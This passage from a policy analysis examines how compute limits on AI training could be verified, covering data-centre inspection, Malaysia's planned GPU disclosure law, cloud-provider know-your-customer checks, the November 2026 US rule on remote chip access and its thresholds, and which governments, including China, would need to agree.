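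However, a state that planned to cheat would avoid its best-known sites. Inspecting them would show that much of the world's capacity was where its owners said it was, but would reveal little about the rest. Scher and Thiergart accept that an international agreement would benefit from monitoring both chips and data centres, and think focusing on data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, where the state has more power over operators.

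The two approaches work best if they start together. Counts at the large sites would provide the first entries in a chip registry, and factory monitoring would add each new chip from the same date. Investigators could then concentrate on chips that appear in sales records but that no site has declared. If the limit is so low that a few thousand chips could break it, Scher and Thiergart are right that chip records should get most of the effort. If the limit is near 10^27 FLOP, site inspections would be more valuable at first, because within months they could cover the places where a violation is most likely.

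### Reporting duties in the host state

A government can learn about many sites by requiring operators to report them. A US executive order of October 2023 did this for clusters with fast internal networks and a capacity of more than 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s in FP16. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that such reporting is administratively workable, although nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if operators wanted to deceive.

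Proposed agreements would set much lower thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten list three that would license or monitor hardware starting at 16, about 100 and about 1,000 H100s. Satellites do not reliably find facilities of these sizes, so other states would struggle to discover that an operator had failed to report.

Malaysia is preparing the most relevant new disclosure law. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced on 12 November 2026 that the law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that the government also wants to know each site's location, its operator and the large cloud companies behind it. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 have begun operating.

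The main purpose is to stop chips from leaving the country. Johari said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and then re-exported them. Six days later, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, he said Malaysia had not yet received evidence that tenants had broken US rules in this way, and asked to see the shipping documents. The government's approach to Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, also changed quickly. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) quotes Johari as saying he could not see which law would justify an investigation if the company had bought GPUs for its own data centres, but Malaysia was investigating by 18 November.

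Comparing chip imports with electricity use could reveal large diversions. A warehouse of non-working replicas, like the one in the alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme, would draw almost no power. But Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argues that power use alone can't give an accurate chip count. Chips have different power ratings (700 watts for an H100, 1,000 for a B200), their actual use varies with the work, and the rest of the building uses power too.

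Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 GPUs and would draw 10 MW with all of them at full load. Epoch AI finds that AI data centres typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity, so a reading between 6 and 8 MW would look normal. If the tenant secretly exported 2,500 GPUs and ran the rest at 80%, the site would still average 6 MW. Officials would have to visit and count the chips to detect that a quarter of them were missing.

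Johari has not said whether operators must report GPU models and serial numbers or whether officials will inspect sites. Without serial numbers, Malaysia could not match its records to those of Nvidia and the server builders. He has offered to confirm to US authorities which facilities hold particular GPUs. This would help them enforce US export rules.

The plan has since narrowed. Johari told a Malaysian newspaper that disclosure would apply only to GPUs under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Chips from Huawei and other Chinese designers would probably fall outside it, so the register would help track American chips but would not be a full inventory of Malaysia's AI capacity. The government expects to present a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027, which leaves time to add serial numbers and a right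 of entry.

Even under a strong law, site operators couldn't answer some questions. The ministry doesn't yet have details of the data centres' Chinese customers, partly because confidentiality agreements bind most operators. Some operators provide only the building, power and cooling, while tenants bring their own servers and may rent them out to others. Such an operator could let officials read the meters and count the servers, but might not know who was using them.

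## Assessing cloud providers

A cloud provider rents out servers in a data centre, which it may own or lease space in, and its customers run their programs on its chips remotely. It usually knows who is using the servers because it has to bill its customers. Its billing records link a named customer to a number of chips and a length of time, which no record further up the supply chain does.

### What a provider can see

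*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers can use data they already collect to determine how much computation a customer's job used and whether it was large-scale training or something else.

A cloud provider can estimate how much computation a customer performed from the number of chip-hours on the bill. An H100 running in FP16 at 40% utilisation performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so a customer who has paid for 7 million H100-hours could have performed about 10^25 FLOP. A provider that doesn't know the utilisation can use the chip's peak speed to calculate an upper limit, which in this example is 2.5 times as high.

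The provider can identify the type of job with the same kind of classifier a data-centre inspector can use. According to Ansari, the useful signals are power and network traffic across the cluster, and how busy each server's processor cores and memory connections are. The classifier with 95% accuracy covered ten model designs, but its accuracy drops when a customer spreads the work over several providers.

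| Fact | The provider's evidence | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Account, contract and bank details | A front company |
| Who benefits from the work | Usually the customer's word | A reseller, or a firm training a model for someone else |
| Number of chips and hours | Its own records | Renting from several providers |
| Type of job | Network traffic, power use and chip activity | Work disguised to look like something else |
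| Code, data and finished model | Nothing, unless the customer grants access | Encryption and contracts |

Customers can encrypt the data they store and send. A newer technique, confidential computing, also protects data while the chip processes it, so the provider's staff can't read it. Neither hides how many chips are running or how much traffic passes between them. Contracts often forbid a provider to look at a customer's code even where it technically could. Heim and colleagues therefore think that providers cannot yet check details such as which data a customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. Confidential computing might eventually let a customer prove one such fact without revealing the rest.

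Intermediaries can obscure who uses the chips. If a reseller rents 5,000 chips and divides them among its own customers, the provider's records may be accurate but list only the reseller.

### When the provider is also the developer

Billing records are credible partly because two companies with opposing interests rely on them. The provider wants payment for every hour, and the customer will dispute charges for hours it didn't use. A developer that trains on its own machines has no such records. It may keep equally detailed logs, but they are the developer's own account of what it did.

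This is a large gap, because the biggest cloud companies are also among the biggest AI developers. Google trains its models on its own chips, and Alibaba and Tencent both develop models and rent out computing power. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most advanced AI research took place at such companies or in partnership with them. Partnerships, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI, are an intermediate case. The two companies keep separate books, but a provider whose business depends on its customer's success has less reason to report that customer.

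Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to a company's internal computing as to computing for outside customers, so that a company can't escape them by describing its computing as internal. Those duties would produce a report, but a verifier would still have to check it against something the developer doesn't control, such as chip deliveries, electricity use or a count by inspectors. Enforcement is also harder for internal computing, because a provider can disconnect an outside customer that breaks the rules, but nobody can expect a company to disconnect itself.

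### Know-your-customer checks

Banks have to establish who their customers are before they open an account, a duty called know-your-customer checks (KYC). Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed the same for companies that rent out AI chips. US providers then had no obligation to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced chips. The scheme would work roughly as follows:

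1. The government sets a compute threshold in total operations, high enough to leave out customers who are nowhere near the most advanced models, and revises it as training becomes more efficient.
2. Providers check the identity of large customers, including who owns them.
3. Providers add up each customer's chip-hours, convert them into operations and flag customers who reach a set fraction of the threshold.
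4. They keep records, look for signs of fraud and report any customer that fits a high-risk profile supplied by the government.
5. The government can order providers to refuse service to particular customers.

Egan and Heim preferred this to a July 2023 bill that would have banned cloud access for Chinese users. Their main argument was that renting out chips allows more control than exporting them. A seller can't recall an exported chip, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster that nobody outside can observe. A rented chip stays with the provider, which can see how much each customer uses and cut off access at any time. A government could therefore allow small jobs and stop only the large ones. Egan and Heim also feared that a ban would make American providers lose business while China built up its own capacity or rented elsewhere.

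The argument is persuasive for verification as well as restriction, because a Chinese developer renting from an American provider leaves records that it wouldn't leave if it used computing power in China. But it works only if the provider knows who the customer really is. Nvidia's quick approval of the newly created Megaspeed suggests that such checks can be shallow when the customer is about to spend a lot of money.

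### Record-keeping, verification and enforcement

Heim and colleagues extended the idea in 2024. They compared cloud providers to airlines, which keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse boarding when the rules require it. Providers would have four roles:

- As securers, they protect models and data from theft.
- As record-keepers, they store basic facts about who used how much computing power, so that investigators can later trace a model to its developer.
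- As verifiers, they check customers' identities and some of their claims, for example whether a training run stayed below a reporting threshold.
- As enforcers, they refuse or withdraw service, for example from a developer without a required licence.

Record-keeping needs little beyond what providers already do. Ansari rates using billing records as deployable now and KYC as needing some further engineering, mainly because providers would have to coordinate. Verifying the type of job would depend on classifiers that are still untested against evasion. Enforcement is technically simple, but it can make the provider's records less reliable, because a developer that expects to be cut off has a reason to hide behind a front company or disguise its work.

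### Which proposals became law

The US executive order of October 2023 called for American providers to identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues proposed adding verification and enforcement to these duties. The duties lapsed with the rest of the order in January 2025.

| Measure | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
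| US executive order, October 2023 | Providers identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs; developers report runs above 10^26 FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Developers notify the Commission of models above 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| Remote Access Security Act (US) | The Commerce Department may require licences for remote access to controlled chips | Passed by the House only |
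| Cloud Security Act (US) | Providers may report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department | Introduced in June 2026 |
| BIS rule on remote access (US) | Licences for data centres that give Chinese and certain other companies large amounts of computing power | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The EU's threshold applies to a model's developer, not to the company that rents out the chips. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) also points out that the American and European thresholds cover only training. A developer can make a smaller model more capable by giving it more computation when it answers, and such thresholds would not count that computation.

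The Cloud Security Act is much weaker than what Egan and Heim proposed. It would allow providers to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries but not require them to, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A provider has little incentive to report a suspicious customer it is making money from.

### Chinese companies renting abroad

For years, US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips but did not clearly stop them from renting the same chips in another country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. But in May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS told suppliers to treat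 it as a warning sign if a cloud provider was training models for a company headquartered in China, since the models might have military uses.

The best evidence that large Chinese companies rent or build capacity abroad is what they tell investors. After BIS announced the new rule in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", no matter when a company had started leasing or building capacity abroad. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that he expected delays in training Tencent's next models. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres outside China.

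Other accounts add detail but have weaker evidence. Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese AI companies were hurrying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad before the rules tightened. One large cloud company had discussed doing so internally, and smaller AI laboratories were considering it in Southeast Asia. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that all of this came from three unnamed people. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, who said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If he is right, the companies could have rented the chips legally or obtained smuggled ones.

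The market's reaction suggests that the rentals were substantial. Leon reports in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* that the rule left sellers looking for new buyers for thousands of B300 chips meant for data centres serving Chinese firms, and that B300 rental prices fell by about 7% in a month. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had estimated that rented foreign capacity could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

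### The November 2026 rule

BIS's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on 19 November 2026. Its main purpose is to control what data centres outside the United States do with American-controlled chips. It also formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule, tightens the checks on foundries and packagers and requires licences for shipments to five countries.

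A licence is required when a data centre provides more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to a restricted company. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips involved. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 24 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is therefore restricted.

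| Party | When it needs a licence |
|---|---|
| Exporter, server maker or distributor | It knows that the hardware is going to a data centre that exceeds the line, or will |
| Data-centre owner or operator | It starts to exceed the line with chips it already has |
| Data centre that exceeded the line before the rule | By 17 February 2027, if it wants to continue |

The second row is the most unusual because an operator may need a licence without shipping anything. BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer of the chips. WilmerHale points out that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing them, and that foreign data centres run by American companies are not exempt. Suppliers must also tell buyers about the licence requirement, so an operator can't easily claim later that it didn't know.

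Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among buildings. The rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", meaning sites that are physically or digitally connected and share their computing resources as one system. If three sites with 300 H100s each balanced one Chinese customer's work between them, their combined 14.2 million TPP would exceed the threshold.

The rule also covers indirect access. Katten explains that it applies when a customer from an unrestricted country trains a model for a restricted company, helps to train one or provides the company with models. It would apply to a Brazilian start-up that rented 2,000 H100s to train a model for a firm in Shanghai, even if the firm never logged in.

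BIS expects suppliers to obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks, including whether people or companies from restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. Holland & Knight reads this as requiring suppliers to check who controls a company as well as who owns it. If the data centre refuses or is unable to provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, and the supplier has to resolve the doubt before it ships.

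For verification, this presumption may be the most useful part of the rule, because a data centre operator that withholds information can lose its supply of chips. Many operators in Malaysia have confidentiality agreements with their Chinese customers and now have to choose between honouring those agreements and buying from Nvidia. But the information goes to the supplier, and BIS sees it only on request or when somebody applies for a licence. The rule doesn't create a register of customers or require reports on which models they train.

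Data centres that already provided a "significant" amount of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February, to get a licence. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions". A&O Shearman notes that BIS has not defined "significant" but thinks it probably refers to the same 12 million TPP. BIS will decide applications case by case. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) lists open questions, including how BIS will judge applications and what happens to a data centre that applies in time but has no licence by the deadline.

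BIS also says an older rule already applied to some of these arrangements. By its reading, exporters have always needed a licence if a restricted company was the buyer or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. A Chinese firm that rented 300 of the 500 H100s in a small data centre would be well below 12 million TPP but still fall under the older rule. BIS is encouraging companies that read the rule differently to report themselves.

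### The exemption for recommender systems

No licence is needed for computing power that a customer uses only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop or videos on a social network. Systems that generate new content, such as text, images or software, don't qualify. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much capacity it gets and what checks the supplier made. Katten notes that BIS contradicts this exemption in its introduction to the rule, where it says that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence.

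If the exemption stands, applying it requires knowing what the chips are doing. A Chinese retailer could rent 10,000 H100s to recommend products. If it secretly switched them all to training a language model, in FP16 at 40% utilisation, it could reach about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, three times the EU's higher threshold. The provider might notice a change in network traffic. But recommender systems also need training, and nobody has published a test of whether a provider can tell that training from language model training when the customer is trying to hide the switch.

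### How much training 12 million TPP allows

Because TPP is speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, dividing by the bit length gives back the speed. In FP16:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17

An H100 scores about 15,800 TPP, so this is the capacity of about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they perform 3 × 10^17 operations per second. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes them 3.3 million seconds, or about 39 days, and one of 10^25 FLOP takes over a year. In FP8 the same chips have the same TPP but work twice as fast:

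| Size of training run | Time in FP16 | Time in FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 3.9 days | 1.9 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 39 days | 19 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 386 days | 193 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |

The line is therefore too high to enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP, since a customer just below it could break that limit in under six weeks. It fits a limit of 10^25 FLOP better. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 50% utilisation would take 2,600 H100s, which have 41 million TPP, more than three times the line. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP or above, the line would cover many customers who could not break the limit in a practical amount of time. WilmerHale calls the line low and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

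BIS's line also applies to the computing capacity available to a customer at any one time, whereas the threshold Egan and Heim proposed would add up the customer's operations over time. A Chinese developer who rented 700 H100s would stay below BIS's line indefinitely but would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 14 months in FP16. But a capacity line also counts chips that run finished models, which training thresholds don't cover.

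### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS may have exceeded its powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, but it doesn't explicitly mention using a chip remotely. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to add this power, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. The role of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council in directing the work adds to the doubts. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

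The House passed the bill, the Remote Access Security Act, on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. The Senate has passed neither version, and if it doesn't pass one before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

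The November rule applies to the chips and what their holder does with them. The Act would let the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access itself if the department found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, cites an expert at Columbia University who thinks this power could directly cover the rental of computing power. The Act would give the rule a stronger legal basis and make it easier to regulate providers that shipped no hardware.

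The AI Overwatch Act may also create a similar power. Eastland reports that the Act, one of the three chip bills due to go into the annual defence bill, contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI firms, with McCormick's backing.

### Privacy

Critics object that KYC for cloud services conflicts with privacy law. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, mention this objection and doubt that large-scale monitoring of what customers do would be legal or commercially viable. Companies also use the cloud for medical records, legal files and unreleased products, and they might leave a provider that searched this material.

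Egan and Heim reply that their scheme needs only what providers already know. Providers have to count chip-hours anyway, and a high threshold would limit identity checks to a few companies. This is a good answer for training runs, since a customer who rents thousands of chips is almost never a private individual. It is weaker for inference, where the useful evidence may be in the questions millions of people ask. Goemans and colleagues suggest looking at selected records only when several warning signs coincide, such as an unusual jump in computation and an automated flag for dangerous content.

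### Splitting work among providers

A customer can also rent from several providers so that none of them sees the whole job. Suppose five unconnected providers each rent 700 H100s to companies that secretly share a Chinese owner. Each provider is below BIS's threshold, but together the chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 84 days in FP16 at 40% utilisation. The providers' sites count as linked data centres if the customer joins them into one system, but a provider that sees only its own 700 chips may not know this has happened.

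Egan and Heim propose that providers share information and flag customers well before they reach the threshold. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP and providers issued a warning at a tenth of that, each of the five providers would flag its customer after about 42 days. Somebody would then have to discover that the five companies had one owner. If the owner split the run equally among 20 providers, each would see only 5% of it and none would issue a warning.

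A central office that added up chip-hours by ultimate owner would resolve most of this objection. Providers are competitors, though, and might worry that sharing customer data breaks antitrust law, so Egan and Heim recommend official guidance on what they may share. Splitting also slows the customer's work, because connections between sites are much slower than connections inside one building, but this slowdown is shrinking as developers get better at training across sites.

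### Customers' move to foreign suppliers

If American rules make renting difficult, customers may go to providers that don't follow those rules. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares today's proposals with a law he voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

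Huawei's growth came before the November rule and in a market where Nvidia already faced restrictions, so it doesn't show what the rule will do. Moving to a foreign cloud company does little to avoid the rule while that company uses Nvidia chips, because the rule applies to the chips wherever they are. James Chai of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore told CNA that Chinese AI firms still depend heavily on the most advanced Nvidia hardware.

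The objection is stronger for verification than for restriction. A Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia leaves records with a provider that the United States can pressure. If the same developer moves to Huawei chips in a Chinese data centre, only Chinese companies and the Chinese government can see what it does. The rule allows for licences, which could have preserved some of these records, but sellers have gone further than it requires. Leon reports that Nvidia's sellers will no longer supply cloud companies that rent any capacity to Chinese clients, whereas Nvidia previously let them rent up to half of their capacity to such clients.

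Heim and colleagues think the lasting solution is for many countries to adopt the same rules, so that customers gain nothing by moving. American providers and the US government could start a KYC scheme for American data centres without anyone else's consent. Covering data centres in Malaysia or Singapore would be easier with those governments' help, although the US government could use its control over chip supplies to insist. The Chinese government would have to agree to any scheme covering Alibaba's and Tencent's clouds inside China, and would probably expect a comparable view of American providers in return.

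## Working out which governments must agree

Dozens of firms make, move and rent out AI chips, but far fewer governments have authority over them, so an analyst can reduce a long list of firms to a short list of governments. The list depends on the claim being verified, because a government that is essential for one claim may be irrelevant to another.

### From firms to the smallest group of governments

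A government can matter to a measure in several ways. It may be able to order a firm to share records or refuse a customer. It may decide whether inspectors can enter a building. It may also be the party that has to believe the result. To find the smallest group that can make a measure work, an analyst can go through these steps:

1. List the plants and sites the measure depends on, with each one's share of the flow.
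2. For each site, name the governments that can give the firm the necessary order and those that can admit inspectors.
3. Cross out a government if another can do the same job. For example, Washington can make TSMC report on its customers, so a measure that needs only those reports doesn't need Taiwan's formal agreement. But only Taiwan can let an inspector into a fab on the island.
4. Remove the remaining governments one at a time and recalculate the share of the flow still covered. Then try removing them in combinations, since a measure may survive the loss of either of two governments but not both.
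5. Add any government that has to believe the result, even if it controls none of the sites.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will produce chips equal to 23 million H100s and Huawei chips equal to 880,000. If these were the world's whole supply and TSMC made all of Nvidia's chips, inspectors at TSMC would count 96% of new computing capacity. To support a claim that observers have counted at least 90% of it, only the governments that host TSMC's plants, mainly Taiwan's, would have to agree.

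Verifying that nobody in China has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP requires China's agreement, whichever other governments take part, because the missing 4% is enough compute to exceed that limit. In 90 days, 880,000 H100-equivalents could perform 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP in FP16 at 50% utilisation, about 340 times the limit.

Most proposals fit one of the following arrangements:

| Arrangement | What it can do | What it leaves out |
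|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | Refuse chips, tools and memory made with American technology, and demand records from firms that depend on it | Entry to foreign factories, most Chinese-made chips, and any check on the United States itself |
| A group of supplier states | Count nearly all AI chips made outside China, using records from several countries | Most Chinese-made chips, and the use of any chip inside China |
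| An agreement that includes China | Count chips from both supply chains and inspect data centres in both countries | Undeclared sites and states that don't join |

### How American rules reach foreign factories

The United States can act alone mainly because of the foreign direct product rule, a part of its export regulations that covers certain goods made entirely abroad. To see how it works, take a chip that a Taiwanese fab makes for a Chinese customer. The seller has to ask:

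- Is the chip a direct product of listed American technology or software, or did it come from a plant whose essential equipment is?
- Is it a type of chip that the rule covers?
- Is the destination or the buyer one that the rule covers?

If a sale meets all the conditions, the seller needs a licence from BIS even if the chip never enters the United States. Almost every advanced fab meets the first condition because it uses hard-to-replace machines from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. BIS extended the rule to Huawei's chip orders in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September.

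BIS has no police in Taiwan or South Korea, so it relies on the threat of fining firms or cutting them off from American machines, software and spare parts. The threat is strong against TSMC, which couldn't keep its fabs running for long without those supplies, but much weaker against a firm like Huawei, which has already lost most of them.

The rule's reach also depends on how much allies will tolerate. An allied government can refuse to let American officials visit a factory, encourage its firms to replace American parts, or even forbid them to comply, as the European Union has done since 1996 for certain American sanctions. Washington has often avoided testing this tolerance. When BIS extended the rule to foreign chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted tools exported from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. The MATCH Act would replace such exemptions with a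 deadline.

China's rare-earth rules of October 2025, now suspended, reach foreign products in a similar way. According to Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025), they cover certain products when controlled Chinese rare earths make up as little as 0.1% of their value. If Beijing revived the rules, a measure designed for the United States alone would depend partly on China tolerating it.

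The rule can provide records for verification because BIS can attach reporting duties to licences and exemptions. But those records go only to the US government and don't cover its own chips.

### What a group of supplier states adds

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that states in the supply chain can take important action alone, and that even a small group acting together could powerfully shape how AI is governed. Which governments need to agree depends on the purpose. For counting chips, the core group is Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, whose firms dominate fabrication, packaging and memory outside China. For withholding chipmaking tools, it is the United States, the Netherlands and Japan.

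If the Netherlands left the agreement, inspectors could still count every chip that TSMC packages, but China might be able to buy more lithography machines. If South Korea left, the restriction on those machines would survive, but inspectors would lose easy access to the HBM records of SK Hynix and Samsung, which are the best independent check on TSMC's figures.

A group also produces better evidence than the United States alone, because a false count would have to match records in several countries. China might still suspect the members of coordinating a false count, since nearly all of them are American allies or depend on American protection. The larger problem is that their records cover little of what China makes for itself.

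### China's own supply chain

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, SMIC fabricates most of the new ones, and CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is trying to produce HBM for them. Epoch AI built its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from the memory available, because HBM is the scarcest part. Its median is 1.5 million chips:

| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Chips | Approximate H100-equivalents |
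|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably Chinese, of a slower type than HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column counts each 950 as half an H100, based on its rated speed, and assigns the rest of Epoch AI's total to the 910C. Epoch AI expects Ascend chips to perform worse in practice than their rated speeds suggest because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

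Half of these chips probably contain no HBM, so an inspector who identified AI chips by their HBM would miss all 750,000 of the 950PRs. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's input. That stage needs less memory bandwidth, but a developer could still use the chip for training at lower efficiency.

Other estimates differ, sometimes by hundreds of thousands of chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. The 910C and the 950 each contain two processor dies, so that would be enough for at most 800,000 chips. The plan dates from 2025, and Huawei may since have found more memory than it expected. A later *Wall Street Journal* report of 1.5 million chips is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate.

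DIGITIMES expects 2.123 million high-end accelerators from all Chinese companies in 2026, up 136%, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. But *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces figures from the Chinese outlet Guancha that add up to about 1.64 million Chinese-designed accelerators in 2025, of which Huawei shipped 812,000. The two sources probably define an AI accelerator differently. The research firm TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026. Applied to Guancha's total, that rate would give 3 million, almost 900,000 more than DIGITIMES expects.

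The HBM figures are the least certain. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to be enough for about 240,000 chips in 2026. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimates 7 million dies, enough for about 600,000 chips with eight stacks each if 70% of the output is usable. That assumes a "die" means a finished stack; if it means one layer of an eight-layer stack, 7 million dies would supply fewer than 80,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume, that CXMT's share prospectus lists no HBM project, and that Huawei won't name the maker of the HBM it designs.

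Estimates of SMIC's capacity also vary, though this matters less for now. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) puts China's output of relatively advanced chips at under 20,000 wafers in February, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) gives the goal as 100,000 wafers a month. It also puts 2025 capacity at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, but that estimate includes processes as old as 22 nanometres.

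Even the lowest figure seems to be enough for Huawei's plans. Each die in a 950 covers about 400 square millimetres, so a wafer has room for roughly 143. Epoch AI's figure of 1.07 million 950s would require 2.14 million working dies. If only a quarter of the dies worked, that would take 60,000 wafers, or three months' output at 20,000 a month. SMIC also has other customers and products, but the calculation supports the claim in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) that HBM is the bottleneck.

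### Why supplier states cannot verify Chinese output

Supplier states can reduce China's output without its consent. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and only about 1% a year until 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese HBM. But reducing China's output does not verify how much it still produces. If Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei were 10% too low, the count would miss 88,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

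Foreign records used to help more, because the 910Cs that Huawei made in 2025 contained foreign dies and memory. In Epoch AI's breakdown for 2026, only about a third of Huawei's chips have foreign memory. The other 990,000 probably have Chinese memory and dies from SMIC. The Chinese government has authority over all the firms with accurate records of these chips: Huawei, its Chinese suppliers, and customers such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

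The foreign direct product rule can't remove the need for Beijing's agreement. BIS can threaten to cut off a Chinese fab that refuses to share its production log, but the United States and its allies already withhold the most advanced tools from SMIC. Satellites can't count SMIC's dies or match a serial number to a rack, so outsiders can do neither unless Beijing lets them in.

### The draft treaty and its US-China council

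Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped advancing its AI, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, another developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. For their draft agreement to work, the United States and China must therefore join first, and nearly every other country must join later.

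An Executive Council would run the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. Both would have to agree on every new measure, and either could veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, the staff who carry out the verification. The technical body's director could lower a training limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and larger runs would be illegal.

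Chip monitoring would begin with the fabrication of processor dies and HBM and continue through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and installation in a declared data centre. The draft has these requirements:

- Each state submits a register of its chip clusters within 120 days and updates it at least every 90 days.
- States give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and the technical body has to approve the move.
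- A plant that the technical body can't yet track stops making AI chips until it can.

In principle, the last requirement solves the problem of a fab that refuses inspectors, because the host country would then lose its AI chip production. But if the treaty took effect before monitoring was ready, the world would lose about 2 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia and Huawei alone for every month of delay, at 2026 rates. States would need to set up monitoring first or agree on a transition period.

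The draft would also change who controls chipmaking tools. Even sales between member states would need the council's approval, so the United States could block a sale to SMIC. China could likewise block a sale to Intel, which would give it a formal veto over equipment it can't directly restrict today. The United States might find this veto harder to accept than inspections.

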